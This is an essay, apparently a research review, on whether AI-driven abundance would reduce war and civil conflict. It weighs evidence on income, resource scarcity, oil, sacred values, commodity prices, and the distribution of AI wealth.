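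Collier and Hoeffler had run a similar test on their own data, and growth and schooling both stopped being significant predictors. But the test could use only 145 of their 688 periods, because countries that stay at peace throughout add no information to it.

Brückner (2011), in *Country Fixed Effects and Unit Roots*, replied that the link between income and conflict returns when one uses changes in income instead of its level. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* reports that the effect of income does not hold in a world sample with fixed effects, but remains strong in sub-Saharan Africa.

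Income may still affect conflict. A country's income often changes slowly, so a few decades may be too short to reveal its effect, and comparing each country only with itself over time leaves out the fact that rich countries hardly ever have civil wars. But their peace could be due to wealth itself or to the courts, schools and competent officials that usually come with it. AI might make a country rich without giving it any of these, as oil has sometimes done.

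The spread of new medicines and public health measures in the 1940s provides more direct evidence about scarcity. Acemoglu, Ferguson and Johnson (2016), in *Population and Civil War*, found that countries with more deaths from infectious disease before these advances had larger population gains afterwards and more social conflict over the next 40 years. They think the likely reason is that more people were competing for scarce resources in poor countries. This supports realistic conflict theory. It also shows how a technology that saved millions of lives could increase conflict, because the supply of land and jobs did not keep up with population growth.

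### Wars between states

In his 2005 essay *Economic Freedom and Peace*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke called prosperity "sufficient to produce peace". *The Capitalist Peace*, his 2007 article, made a more careful claim, linking economic development, free markets and similar national interests to fewer military disputes. It argued that these three factors explain the peace among democracies, which most scholars attribute to democracy itself.

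Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that this last result depended on questionable choices, such as leaving out certain communist countries and the years before 1966. With different choices, democracy still seemed to matter. His criticism makes it harder to assume that a rich dictatorship would be as peaceful as a rich democracy, though it does not show that development has no effect.

Gartzke's argument also relies on markets, and AI could weaken the ties that markets create. Two countries that buy each other's food and machinery have a reason to stay on good terms, which they would lose if automated farms and factories let each make everything at home. Chinoy and colleagues cite Saumitra Jha's finding that religious conflict is less common today in South Asian cities where long-distance trade once required Hindu and Muslim merchants to cooperate.

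Some evidence suggests that growth makes countries more warlike before it makes them more peaceful. *Violent Adolescence* (Boehmer and Sobek, 2005) examined all states between 1870 and 1992 and found that those at a middle level of development were the most likely to start or join military conflicts, including those over territory and those that killed soldiers.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a country starts a war only when it has both the means and a motive, and that the two are independent. A poor country often has a motive but seldom has the means, while the reverse is true of a rich country.

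| | Chance of having the means | Chance of having a motive | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Rich | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Rich, but with motives that wealth does not satisfy | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the forecast depends on what countries want. Wealth makes the third country peaceful only because it removes most of its motives for fighting. The fourth country wants things money cannot buy, such as influence over its neighbours, and its wealth makes it the most dangerous of all.

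Gartzke has developed a similar idea with Dominic Rohner. *To conquer or compel* presents a model in which development makes states more able to fight far from home but less willing to fight over certain issues. Rich states should then fight less often for land and more often to change other governments' policies. If so, AI-driven growth might bring fewer invasions and more bombing campaigns.

### Hunger and war in small-scale societies

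Small-scale societies offer another test, because many fed themselves from their own land and waters and could not buy food on a world market when theirs ran short. In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), the anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember compared 186 societies, most of them pre-industrial. Fear of unpredictable disasters that destroyed food, such as droughts or plagues of locusts, strongly predicted how often a society went to war, but regular hunger did not.

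Societies that only remembered such disasters fought about as often as those that had recently suffered one. The Embers suggested that people went to war partly to take land or other resources they might need in a future bad year. Children in the more warlike societies also tended to learn to mistrust other people. The Embers' measures are rough because they come from reports by many different ethnographers, and the mistrust could be a result of war as well as a cause.

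If they are right, a reliable supply matters more than a large one. AI might greatly reduce this kind of fear by making food cheap to store and easy to produce in any climate. But a country that got all its food from a few automated systems might fear that a rival would sabotage them, even when its warehouses were full.

Mark Allen and colleagues found more support for a direct link between scarcity and violence. In *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (2016), they compared skeletal injuries in thousands of burials from roughly the 1,500 years before European settlement with satellite estimates of how much plant life each area could support, and with scores for each society's political complexity. Wounds from sharp weapons, such as arrows, were more common where the land was less productive, and productivity predicted them better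 than political complexity did. Skull injuries from blunt weapons were not linked to either factor.

This seems to conflict with the Embers' result, since poor land is a permanent hardship. But poor land may also be less reliable, so that one bad season leaves people with nothing. Modern satellite images are also an imperfect guide to how much food an area produced centuries ago.

The peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast are harder to reconcile with the forecast. The Tlingit, the Haida and their neighbours had salmon, shellfish and sea mammals in quantities few other hunter-gatherers could match. But they also built forts and raided one another, often for captives, whom they kept or sold as slaves. Machines could replace the slaves' work, but not the rank that people gained by owning them.

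Food was plentiful along their coast as a whole, but not in every village. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued in 1984 that salmon runs varied greatly between rivers and years, which gave groups with poor fishing a reason to attack those with better fishing.

The region also gives an example of rivalry becoming less violent. Helen Codere argued in *Fighting with Property* (1950) that during the nineteenth century the Kwakiutl, now usually called the Kwakwaka'wakw, gave up war and competed for prestige through potlatches, ceremonies at which hosts gave away large amounts of blankets and other goods. Trade with Europeans had made giving on this scale possible. But epidemics had killed much of the population, and the colonial authorities used force against raiders, so wealth cannot fully explain the peace.

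### A richer decade with more war

The world economy is much larger than it was a decade ago, but the world is less peaceful. *UCDP* (2026), the latest yearly count by Uppsala University's conflict data programme, lists 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people that year. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, calls 2025 the third deadliest year since 1989.

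The Global Peace Index fell for the twelfth year in a row, as 99 countries became less peaceful and 62 became more peaceful. It combines 23 measures, including military spending and relations with neighbours, so a country can fall in the ranking without anyone being killed. One of them, the homicide rate, has improved since 2008.

These figures count against Gartzke's statement that prosperity is enough to produce peace. Russia was far richer when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than in the 1990s. The figures are much less useful for judging the weaker claim that prosperity lowers the risk of war.

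One reason is that growth and war have often happened in different places. The world's average income can rise because factory workers in Vietnam are earning more, even while a war ruins Sudan. Since 2008, the 25 least peaceful countries have deteriorated by an average of 18.9 percent on the index, and the 25 most peaceful by 0.3 percent.

A few leaders' decisions also have a large effect on the number of deaths. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 percent of battle deaths in 2025, and massacres in and around one Sudanese city, El Fasher, were the main reason deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians reached their highest level in over 30 years (Uppsala University). Far fewer people would have died if two or three leaders had chosen differently, whatever happened to world income.

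No one knows how many wars there would have been without the growth. More poor countries might have had civil wars, but growth may also have helped to cause some of the fighting. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 16 middle powers today, up from nine in 1991. It also counts 103 countries with some involvement in a foreign conflict in the past five years, up from 59 in 2008. Most of these countries were supporting a government against rebels. Boehmer and Sobek's results suggest that such involvement would increase as more countries became rich enough to intervene abroad but not rich enough to lose interest in doing so.

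### Beyond the range of the data

None of these countries has had abundance close to what AI might bring. The richest of the three in Fearon and Laitin's estimates had about 17 times the income of the poorest, while Drexler's model assumes 1000-fold growth. The surveys of zero-sum thinking are no better a guide, because the growth rates that Chinoy and colleagues studied span only about ten percentage points. If the line they fitted continued far beyond that range, a person who grew up while the economy grew by 50 percent a year would score almost 0.2 lower, a substantial difference, but nobody knows whether the line continues.

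Rich countries' risk of civil war is already only about 1 percent a decade, so they would gain little even if more wealth eliminated it. Their larger worry is war with one another, but too few such wars have occurred since 1945 to estimate how another tenfold rise in income would affect that risk.

The evidence is much more relevant to poor countries. If AI raised incomes in the poorest countries to the level of a rich country in 1985, they would enter a range that researchers have observed and in which civil war is rare. Fearon and Laitin's estimates suggest that the risk of civil war over a decade could fall from 18 percent to 1 percent. How much the risk actually fell would depend on whether the new income also paid for competent police, courts and roads, or simply came from machines that someone else owned.

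## What have wars been fought over?

To judge whether abundance would prevent wars between states, we can ask whether it would have given the leaders who started earlier wars what they wanted. A king who invaded his neighbour for its silver mines might have stayed at home if he already had plenty of silver. But if he invaded to make other kings fear him, more silver would only have paid for a bigger army.

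### Ninety-four wars

In *Why Nations Fight*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2010) tried to count how often leaders went to war for each kind of reason. He concluded that only a minority of wars were fought for security or material gain, and that most were fought for revenge or standing, by which he means a state's rank in the eyes of other states.

Lebow's *The Past and Future of War*, an article based on the same data, describes his method. He listed the wars between states from 1648 to 2008 that killed at least 1,000 people in combat, about 150 in all, then kept the 94 that involved a great power or a state trying to become one. He used documents and histories to judge why the states that started each war did so. Some wars had more than one motive, so he counted 107 motives in total.

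| Motive | What it covers | Times counted | Share of all motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Gaining or keeping a high rank among states | 62 | 58% |
| Security | Protecting territory, independence or the regime | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | Usually, regaining land lost in an earlier war | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | Gaining wealth | 8 | 7% |
| Other | For example, officers attacking without orders | 7 | 7% |

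By this count, material interest played a part in about one war in twelve. Abundance might not have prevented even these, because some had other motives too. Lebow's clearest example of a war for material gain is the British and French takeover of Egypt in 1882, but he thinks standing was an important secondary motive.

Scarcity may also have contributed to wars that he classed under security. Japan attacked the United States and the European colonies in Asia in 1941 after an American-led oil embargo had made its leaders desperate. Even if every security war had been about scarce resources, which is surely an overestimate, abundance could have removed a motive from at most 27 of the 94 wars, or 29 percent.

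Most wars for material gain took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when leaders believed that the world's wealth was finite. Lebow thinks this motive declined once people came to see trade and investment as good for both sides. That supports Hassabis's view that zero-sum thinking about resources encourages conflict. But the change happened long before AI, so AI has fewer such wars left to prevent. Of the wars Lebow counted, standing was a motive in 21 of 24 in the nineteenth century, when Europe was industrialising, and in 17 of 31 in the twentieth.

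Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, examined 88 wars and military interventions since 1945, including those that involved no great power. Very few had an identifiable economic motive, and it was the main motive in even fewer. He thinks the great powers were among the first to learn that war does not make a country richer, but among the last to learn that it no longer brings prestige. He also found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases, so better judgement might have prevented more of these wars than greater wealth would have.

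### How reliable are the motives?

It is difficult to work out why someone started a war, especially if that person died 300 years ago. Moody, reviewing Lebow's *Why Nations Fight*, was not convinced that Lebow could identify motives from other historians' books. Many conquests also serve several purposes. When Frederick the Great took Silesia from Austria in the 1740s, Prussia gained a rich province and a higher rank in Europe, and Frederick might not have known which he wanted more. Coker (2011), also reviewing the book, notes that standing was only a secondary motive in some of the 62 wars, though he calls the study perhaps the most systematic on the causes of war.

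Lebow tried not to favour his own theory. For example, he counted the First World War under both security and standing, although he thinks standing mattered more. He could still be wrong about particular wars. He writes that a desire for wealth was undoubtedly a major reason for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, blames Saddam Hussein's fear of the United States, citing Iraqi government records that American forces seized in 2003.

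Lebow's count also gives small and huge wars equal weight, though he reports that nine wars caused about 90 percent of the casualties in wars involving great powers. Hitler wanted farmland in the east for German settlers, but Lebow put his invasion of the Soviet Union under "other" because he thinks it defies rational explanation. Moving the invasion to material interest would barely change his count of wars by motive, but it would add many millions of deaths to the toll of wars fought partly for land and food.

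Lebow's 94 wars also exclude civil wars and wars between minor powers, where poverty may have been more important. He recorded motives only for the states that started the wars. The states they attacked were usually fighting for their own security.

### The argument about oil

In her book *The Oil Wars Myth*, Emily Meierding of the Naval Postgraduate School found no "classic oil war", meaning a severe conflict that a country started to get oil. She examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over places that had oil or gas, or that people believed had them. If countries fight over any resource, oil should be the most likely one, since armies and economies have both depended on it.

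She did find about 20 brief "oil spats", most of which killed nobody. During the Second World War, Germany advanced into the Caucasus and Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies to seize oil, but both countries needed it for wars they had already started. She classes Iraq's invasion of Kuwait separately, as a desperate gamble by a leader who thought his survival depended on it.

Meierding's explanation is that seizing oil is too difficult and risky. The attacker has to win a war without wrecking the wells, control a hostile population and withstand sanctions or a counterattack. Foreign companies may then refuse to invest. Buying the oil is usually much easier. She expects no "peace dividend" from cheaper oil because countries were not fighting over it in the first place.

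Cheap oil may even have contributed to the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq was deep in debt after its war with Iran, and falling oil prices made its economic crisis worse. Saddam believed the United States was pushing prices down by encouraging Kuwait to pump too much. Meierding warns in the book's conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, that governments short of oil revenue may also pick quarrels abroad to distract their citizens.

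The same chapter reports Aaron Wolf's finding that states fought no wars and only seven skirmishes over water between 1918 and 1994. This weakens the case for Hassabis's hope that desalination would bring peace, at least between states. Desalination could still relieve much thirst and resentment.

Other researchers have found that oil does make conflict between states more likely. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner report in *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* that the presence of oil and its distance from the border both helped predict conflicts after the Second World War. They theorise that a country has more reason to fight when its neighbour's oil lies just across the border.

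Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. He used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells. Governments choose where to permit drilling, but whether the wells find a giant field is largely luck, so he could compare pairs of neighbouring countries that had drilled equally often but with different results. Giant discoveries in general had no clear effect on conflict. But when the field lay in an area that both countries could claim under international norms, their chance of a military conflict in a given year rose by 11.69 percentage points, a large increase given that the average pair of neighbours had such a conflict in only 4.6 percent of years.

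Kikuta's measure includes threats and shows of force as well as battles, so his result does not refute Meierding's claim that countries avoid wars for oil. But it suggests she is too quick to rule out the possibility that abundant energy would reduce conflict. If energy became so cheap that nobody cared about a new gas field, some naval confrontations might not happen.

The benefit could be smaller than the figure suggests, because people don't value oil only for its price. Kikuta argues that many see it as a symbol of national wealth and treat even a small concession as a loss to the nation. Discoveries in disputed areas led the countries involved to build up their military strength, but did not increase fuel production or government revenue.

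Oil can also cause violence without anyone trying to conquer an oilfield. Meierding notes that oil revenue can pay for attacks on other countries and for rebellions at home. Governments also fight over oil export routes. Abundant energy would remove much of the revenue from oil, so fewer aggressors might be well funded, but more governments might go bankrupt.

### Why land causes so many quarrels

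Two countries can quarrel over the same land for different reasons. The land may have economic value because of its crops or minerals, or strategic value because, for example, it includes a hill that overlooks a capital city. It may also have symbolic value because a nation's founders are buried there or people think of it as home.

Drexler expected abundance to make fighting over resources in the South China Sea look absurd. Meierding thinks countries are already unlikely to fight a war over the oil there but might fight over the sea's fish, shipping lanes or China's ambition to dominate the region.

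| What countries want in the South China Sea | Kind of value | What abundance could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, oil and gas | Economic | Food and energy could come from elsewhere |
| Shipping lanes, and islands big enough for airfields | Strategic | Little, while the countries fear one another |
| Leadership of the region and recognition of old claims | Symbolic | Nothing directly |

AI could replace only the economic value of land. New weapons might change how countries fight and make a particular hill or island less useful to an army, but they could just as easily make another place more useful. Land with strategic value also creates a commitment problem, because a country that gives up a mountain pass to avoid one war will be easier to invade in the next.

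Claims to land often have little to do with what it produces. To map the areas that more than one country could claim, Kikuta looked for land that a country had lost since the Second World War, land where members of its main ethnic group lived under foreign rule without political representation, and overlapping rights at sea. If farmers in a lost province grew ten times as much wheat, their former government would have just as good a claim to the province.

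Losing land can also provoke another war. Lebow found that wars of revenge were almost always attempts to recover territory. In eight of them, a weak or declining state attacked a great power and failed to get its land back. Some of these states lost more land, as the Ottoman Empire did when it gave up Bessarabia to Russia in 1812. Such attacks are hard to explain as rational attempts to gain wealth.

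### Offering money for something sacred

Some people refuse to give up land at any price. Psychologists call something a sacred value, whether or not it is religious, when people will not exchange it for money or other material benefits. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how Israelis and Palestinians responded to offers of material benefits in exchange for compromising on such values.

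Researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some treated the issue as sacred, meaning that they ruled out compromise however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46 percent said that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes as sacred. About 80 percent of the refugees treated the right of return as sacred.

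The researchers ran two experiments with each group. They randomly gave each person one of three versions of a peace deal: the compromise alone, with a material benefit, or with a symbolic concession from the other side. All the deals included a Jewish state and a Palestinian state.

| Who responded | Compromise by their own side | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
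| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
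| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as historically legitimate, without admitting refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
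| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle only in the Palestinian state | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

People who did not consider the issue sacred opposed the deal less when it came with a material benefit. The same benefit made those who did consider it sacred angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Ginges and colleagues think these people saw the offer as an attempt to put a price on a moral duty.

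Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. The concessions roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Intense support for violence among settlers fell to about a quarter of its former level. People did not think these concessions made the deal any more likely to succeed, so they were apparently responding to the gesture itself. Similarly, a Hamas spokesman told the researchers in 2006 that Israel should apologise for 1948 before the two sides negotiated over the right of return.

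Later work by some of the same researchers had similar results. In an essay published by Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran reports that material offers also backfired in studies with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as saying this happened even with values that were not originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. So even if abundance ended one quarrel over a resource, people might come to regard some new technology as sacred.

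These experiments have important limits. The deals were hypothetical, and saying one supports violence is much easier than taking part in it. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and make a significant result easier to find. And they did not try steadily larger sums. Earlier researchers had suggested that many sacred values are "pseudosacred", meaning that people find a way to compromise on them if offered enough. An economy transformed by AI could offer each family far more than $1,000 a year.

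The results concern wealth offered in return for a concession, so they also don't show that becoming rich makes people less willing to compromise. People who became prosperous without giving anything up would have no such insult to resent. But offers of peace and prosperity were among those that backfired when they were part of a deal, so a government that made AI's benefits conditional on giving up a holy city could provoke the anger it hoped to prevent.

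### A river and a holy hill

Suppose two countries share a river and both claim a hill that is sacred to both their religions. The river carries 10 cubic kilometres of water a year, and each country needs 7. The upstream country has built a dam and takes all it needs, which leaves its neighbour with 3.

Suppose a downstream country needs 7 units of water, but its upstream neighbour lets through only 3. Cheap energy would let the country desalinate the other 4 on its coast. Its farms would then have enough water, but it would still depend on its neighbour for the 3. To be safe if the neighbour closed its dam, it would need to be able to produce all 7 itself. AI could make that affordable too, which would largely end the dispute over water.

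When two groups claim the same sacred hill, AI could help build a magnificent temple on another hill and carry pilgrims there for free, but most believers would not accept it as a substitute. If each group's government wanted its own flag and police on the sacred hill, one would have to give way or they would have to share.

Ending the water dispute could make the hill easier to discuss, because politicians could no longer blame the other religion's followers for dying crops. But people downstream who might have given up the hill in return for water would no longer need to make that trade.

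The governments could instead publicly recognise each other's historic ties to the hill and apologise for past attacks on worshippers. Judging by the experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, this might calm some of the people who would be enraged by an offer of water or money. The governments would still have to agree on whose police would guard the gate.

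## Who would receive AI's wealth, and what could happen on the way

Rich countries seldom have civil wars, but the risk also depends on how a country makes its money. In Colombia, violence rose more in coffee-growing districts than elsewhere when the world price of coffee fell in the late 1990s, and more in oil-producing districts when the price of oil rose. This is probably because coffee money goes largely to workers, while oil money goes largely to whoever controls the wells.

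AI could enrich the people who work with it or only the people who own it. If its wealth resembles oil wealth, a country could become more violent as it grew richer.

### Wages and loot

*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models an economy with two industries, one that relies mainly on workers and one that relies mainly on capital, such as machines or oil wells. Each person either works or takes what others produce, as thieves and guerrillas do, depending on which pays better.

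A boom in an industry that needs many workers raises wages, so people give up more when they leave work to loot. A boom in an industry that needs few workers makes owners richer but pushes wages down, because industries that need more workers shrink as it expands. Looting then becomes more attractive, since owners have more to steal and workers give up less pay to steal it.

Suppose there are *L* workers, of whom *F* become looters. Together the looters take a share *A* of everyone's income, and this share grows with *F*, but more and more slowly. If the wage is *w* and the owners' total income is *R*, people stop switching from work to looting when

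(*A*/*F*) × [*R* + *w*(*L* − *F*)] = (1 − *A*)*w*

The left side is what each looter gets, and the right side is what each worker keeps. In one of their examples, Dal Bó and Dal Bó assume 100 workers and a share of *A* = *F*/(150 + *F*). The equation then reduces to *F* = *R*/*w* − 50, so the number of looters depends only on the ratio of the owners' income to the wage. The table applies this to invented incomes.

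| What happens | Wage | Owners' income | Looters per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Owners' income rises by a fifth | 1 | 84 | 34 |
| Wages rise by a fifth | 1.2 | 70 | 8 |
| Both rise 1000-fold | 1,000 | 70,000 | 20 |

In the last row, everyone is 1000 times richer, but just as many people loot because the rewards of work and looting have grown equally.

Technical progress can make such an economy poorer. In another of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, making the capital-heavy industry 5 percent more productive raises total output, but further improvements lower it because so many people give up work to loot. The owners can end up worse off too. AI that replaced workers directly, unlike the technology in this example, would push wages down further.

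The model also suggests that a government should subsidise wages instead of giving everyone the same payment, because looters would receive that payment too.

This conclusion is probably too strong, because the model leaves out hunger and the risk that looters will be imprisoned or shot. A universal payment could keep desperate people from stealing food.

### Coffee, oil and bananas

The figures from Colombia come from Dube and Vargas (2013), who tracked violence in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They used world prices because fighting in one Colombian municipality has little effect on those prices. Between 1997 and 2003, the price of coffee fell by 68 percent. As a result, municipalities that grew coffee had 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups and 14 percent more deaths than other municipalities. Wages and working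 hours also fell more in the coffee municipalities, as one would expect if low pay was driving people into armed groups.

Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, which caused paramilitary attacks to rise by an extra 14 percent in oil districts. Local governments there collected more revenue, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased.

Dube and Vargas checked satellite data and found no evidence that ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca, the raw material for cocaine, which might have attracted armed groups. But they compared places within a country already at war, so some of the extra attacks might have happened elsewhere if prices had not changed.

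The pattern extends beyond Colombia. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, reviewed 46 studies of changes in world prices. On average, these changes had no effect on conflict, but higher prices for farm goods reduced it and higher prices for oil increased it. They estimate that a 190 percent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent.

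The result for oil is more consistent than the one for farm goods. When Blair and colleagues used a method that allows the true effect to vary from study to study, the estimate for oil stayed the same, but the estimate for farm goods fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Differences in how much labour farms use may explain some of the variation. In one study they cite, higher banana prices worsened conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit, not where smaller farms that relied more on labour did. This suggests that how people produce a good, and who gets paid for it, can affect conflict more than which good it is.

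Most of these studies include small conflicts as well as wars. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) studied only the outbreak of civil wars, in 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007. He found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices, which is fairly large, cut the risk by about 30 percent. This result depends on holding each country's mix of exports fixed when calculating the price change, a choice that he and Bazzi and Blattman dispute.

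Whether rebels can reach the wealth also matters. Blair and colleagues found that higher prices for minerals from small, informal mines increased conflict, even though these mines employ many people. Diamonds from a riverbed are easy to carry away and hard to guard. Prices for minerals from large commercial mines had no clear effect, but only four estimates covered them. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries in which higher oil prices worsened conflict where the oil was mostly on land but eased it where the oil was mostly offshore. Few rebels can seize an offshore platform, and the government can spend the money from it on soldiers or schools.

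### Is AI more like coffee or oil?

At first, AI could resemble coffee by raising workers' pay. If it helped a nurse do some of a doctor's work, for example, her employer might pay her more. But the AI that Hassabis and Drexler have in mind would do most work by itself, and the income from it would go to the owners of chips, power stations and robots.

In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI wealth to oil wealth. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Most governments need productive citizens to pay taxes, so they have a reason to build schools and run honest courts. A government that gets its income from oil can neglect both. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose their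 reason to invest in people in the same way.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In Saudi Arabia, oil provides about 75 percent. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a share similar to that of Saudi oil, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

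But oil states differ greatly in how they share the money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 births in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt.

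AI could remove that fear. Drago and Laine expect it to help governments spot threats early, and think cheap drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. If they are right, a dictatorship could have very little violence between groups simply because the poorer ones had no chance of winning.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil, and its people are among the richest in the world. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. The countries leading in AI are richer and have stronger institutions than most countries did when they found oil, so their citizens might also vote themselves a share. A pessimist could answer that Norway still needed its people as workers and soldiers, and that voters might lose their power once a government no longer needed them for either role. No country has been in that position,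 so we don't know how long democracy would last under those conditions.

AI also differs from onshore oil because it is harder to loot. A gang can drill into a pipeline, but it can do little with stolen chips unless it has a power supply and engineers. AI may be closer to offshore oil in this respect, which would make small rebellions less profitable. But a group that took over the whole government could tax or seize the data centres. In a country where one ethnic group held power, the others would therefore have more reason to want control of the government.

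Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model is a poor guide to an economy with no human workers, because its result requires looting to be more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy. If machines did both the work and the fighting, who controlled the drones would matter more than how many young men were unemployed.

### Sharing the wealth

Goods might become so cheap that sharing them would require little sacrifice. If food, clothing and housing cost a dollar a day per person, supplying all 8 billion people would cost about $2.9 trillion a year. That is almost 3 percent of what the world produces today, but about 0.003 percent of what an economy 1,000 times larger would produce. In that larger economy, a single government or a few generous billionaires could pay for it.

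This is the best reply to Drago and Laine's bleakest prediction, that ordinary people would be unable to support themselves. Even a little kindness or fear of unrest might be enough to make the powerful support them. But those who received this help would depend on the people who paid for it. A minority that lived on supplies from a hostile majority could have good reason to be afraid, even if it was comfortable.

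A government could also tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Drago and Laine object that a country that did this might fall behind rivals that did not. This is a serious problem for a country in a close race, but less so if it has a secure lead or if rival countries agree on a common minimum tax.

Or the government could give everyone shares in AI companies. It would need to do so early, because the companies could become far more valuable before most people owned any part of them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that this could create a class of people who stay extremely rich forever, while those who began without capital stay poor.

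Giving out shares once is not enough to keep ownership broad. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for part of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes. A government could try to prevent this by banning people from selling more than a small part of their shares, though some would resent being unable to sell what they supposedly owned.

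The rules about who qualifies for payments and shares could also affect relations between groups. If every citizen received $100,000 a year from the country's machines, each new citizen would visibly reduce everyone else's share, unless output grew to match. Voters who had never competed with an immigrant for a job might then have a strong reason to keep immigrants out.

### Blaming immigrants for the robots

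People could lose their jobs to AI years before goods became cheap enough for them to live without work. They might blame the machines or the companies that bought them, but they might also blame other people.

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who worried more about automation also viewed immigrants more negatively. They tended to see immigrants as both a realistic and a symbolic threat.

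The symbolic threat is harder to explain, since a robot on an assembly line does not change anyone's religion or language. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, automation also challenges the tradition of valuing hard work and self-reliance. People who feel they are losing their way of life may become more protective of what remains. If so, replacing their lost wages would solve only part of the problem.

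Surveys cannot show that worrying about automation makes people hostile, because some people may worry about every kind of change. But Gamez-Djokic and Waytz also ran an experiment in which participants decided which employees to lay off. Those told that automation was the reason chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants than those told the company was restructuring (Association for Psychological Science). The company had to cut jobs in both cases, so the need for layoffs does not explain the difference.

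Other experiments found no such effect. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people how many jobs automation might destroy, and their views on immigration and trade did not change (Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019)). People who opposed immigration became neither friendlier nor more hostile to immigrants when they learned that machines were the bigger threat to jobs. Reading a fact about automation may affect people less than having to choose who loses a job.

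### Could machines unite people?

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, suggested that automation might sometimes have the opposite effect and make people less prejudiced. Thinking about robot workers may lead people to pay more attention to what humans have in common and less to race or religion, because people seem more alike when compared with robots. In their experiments, reminding people of the growing number of robot workers reduced prejudice, and participants in a simulated economy paid members of their own group and outsiders more equally.

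This resembles Sherif's first camp, where teaming up against outsiders brought the two groups only a temporary peace.

Both effects could be real. Suppose a factory with 100 workers replaces 50 of them with robots. Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to want someone else dismissed instead, and immigrants are an easy target. If the owner replaces all 100, nobody can save a job by pushing out a colleague, and the workers may unite against the owner or the robots. Partial automation could therefore harm relations between groups more than complete automation, making the years before abundance the most dangerous.

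Machines are also unlikely to remain neutral outsiders, because people will own them, depend on them and perhaps grow fond of them. An American who sees a Chinese military robot will probably think about China rather than what all humans share. The experiments tested reactions to robot workers in general, so they don't show how people would react to robots that belonged to a rival.

### Falling behind in the race

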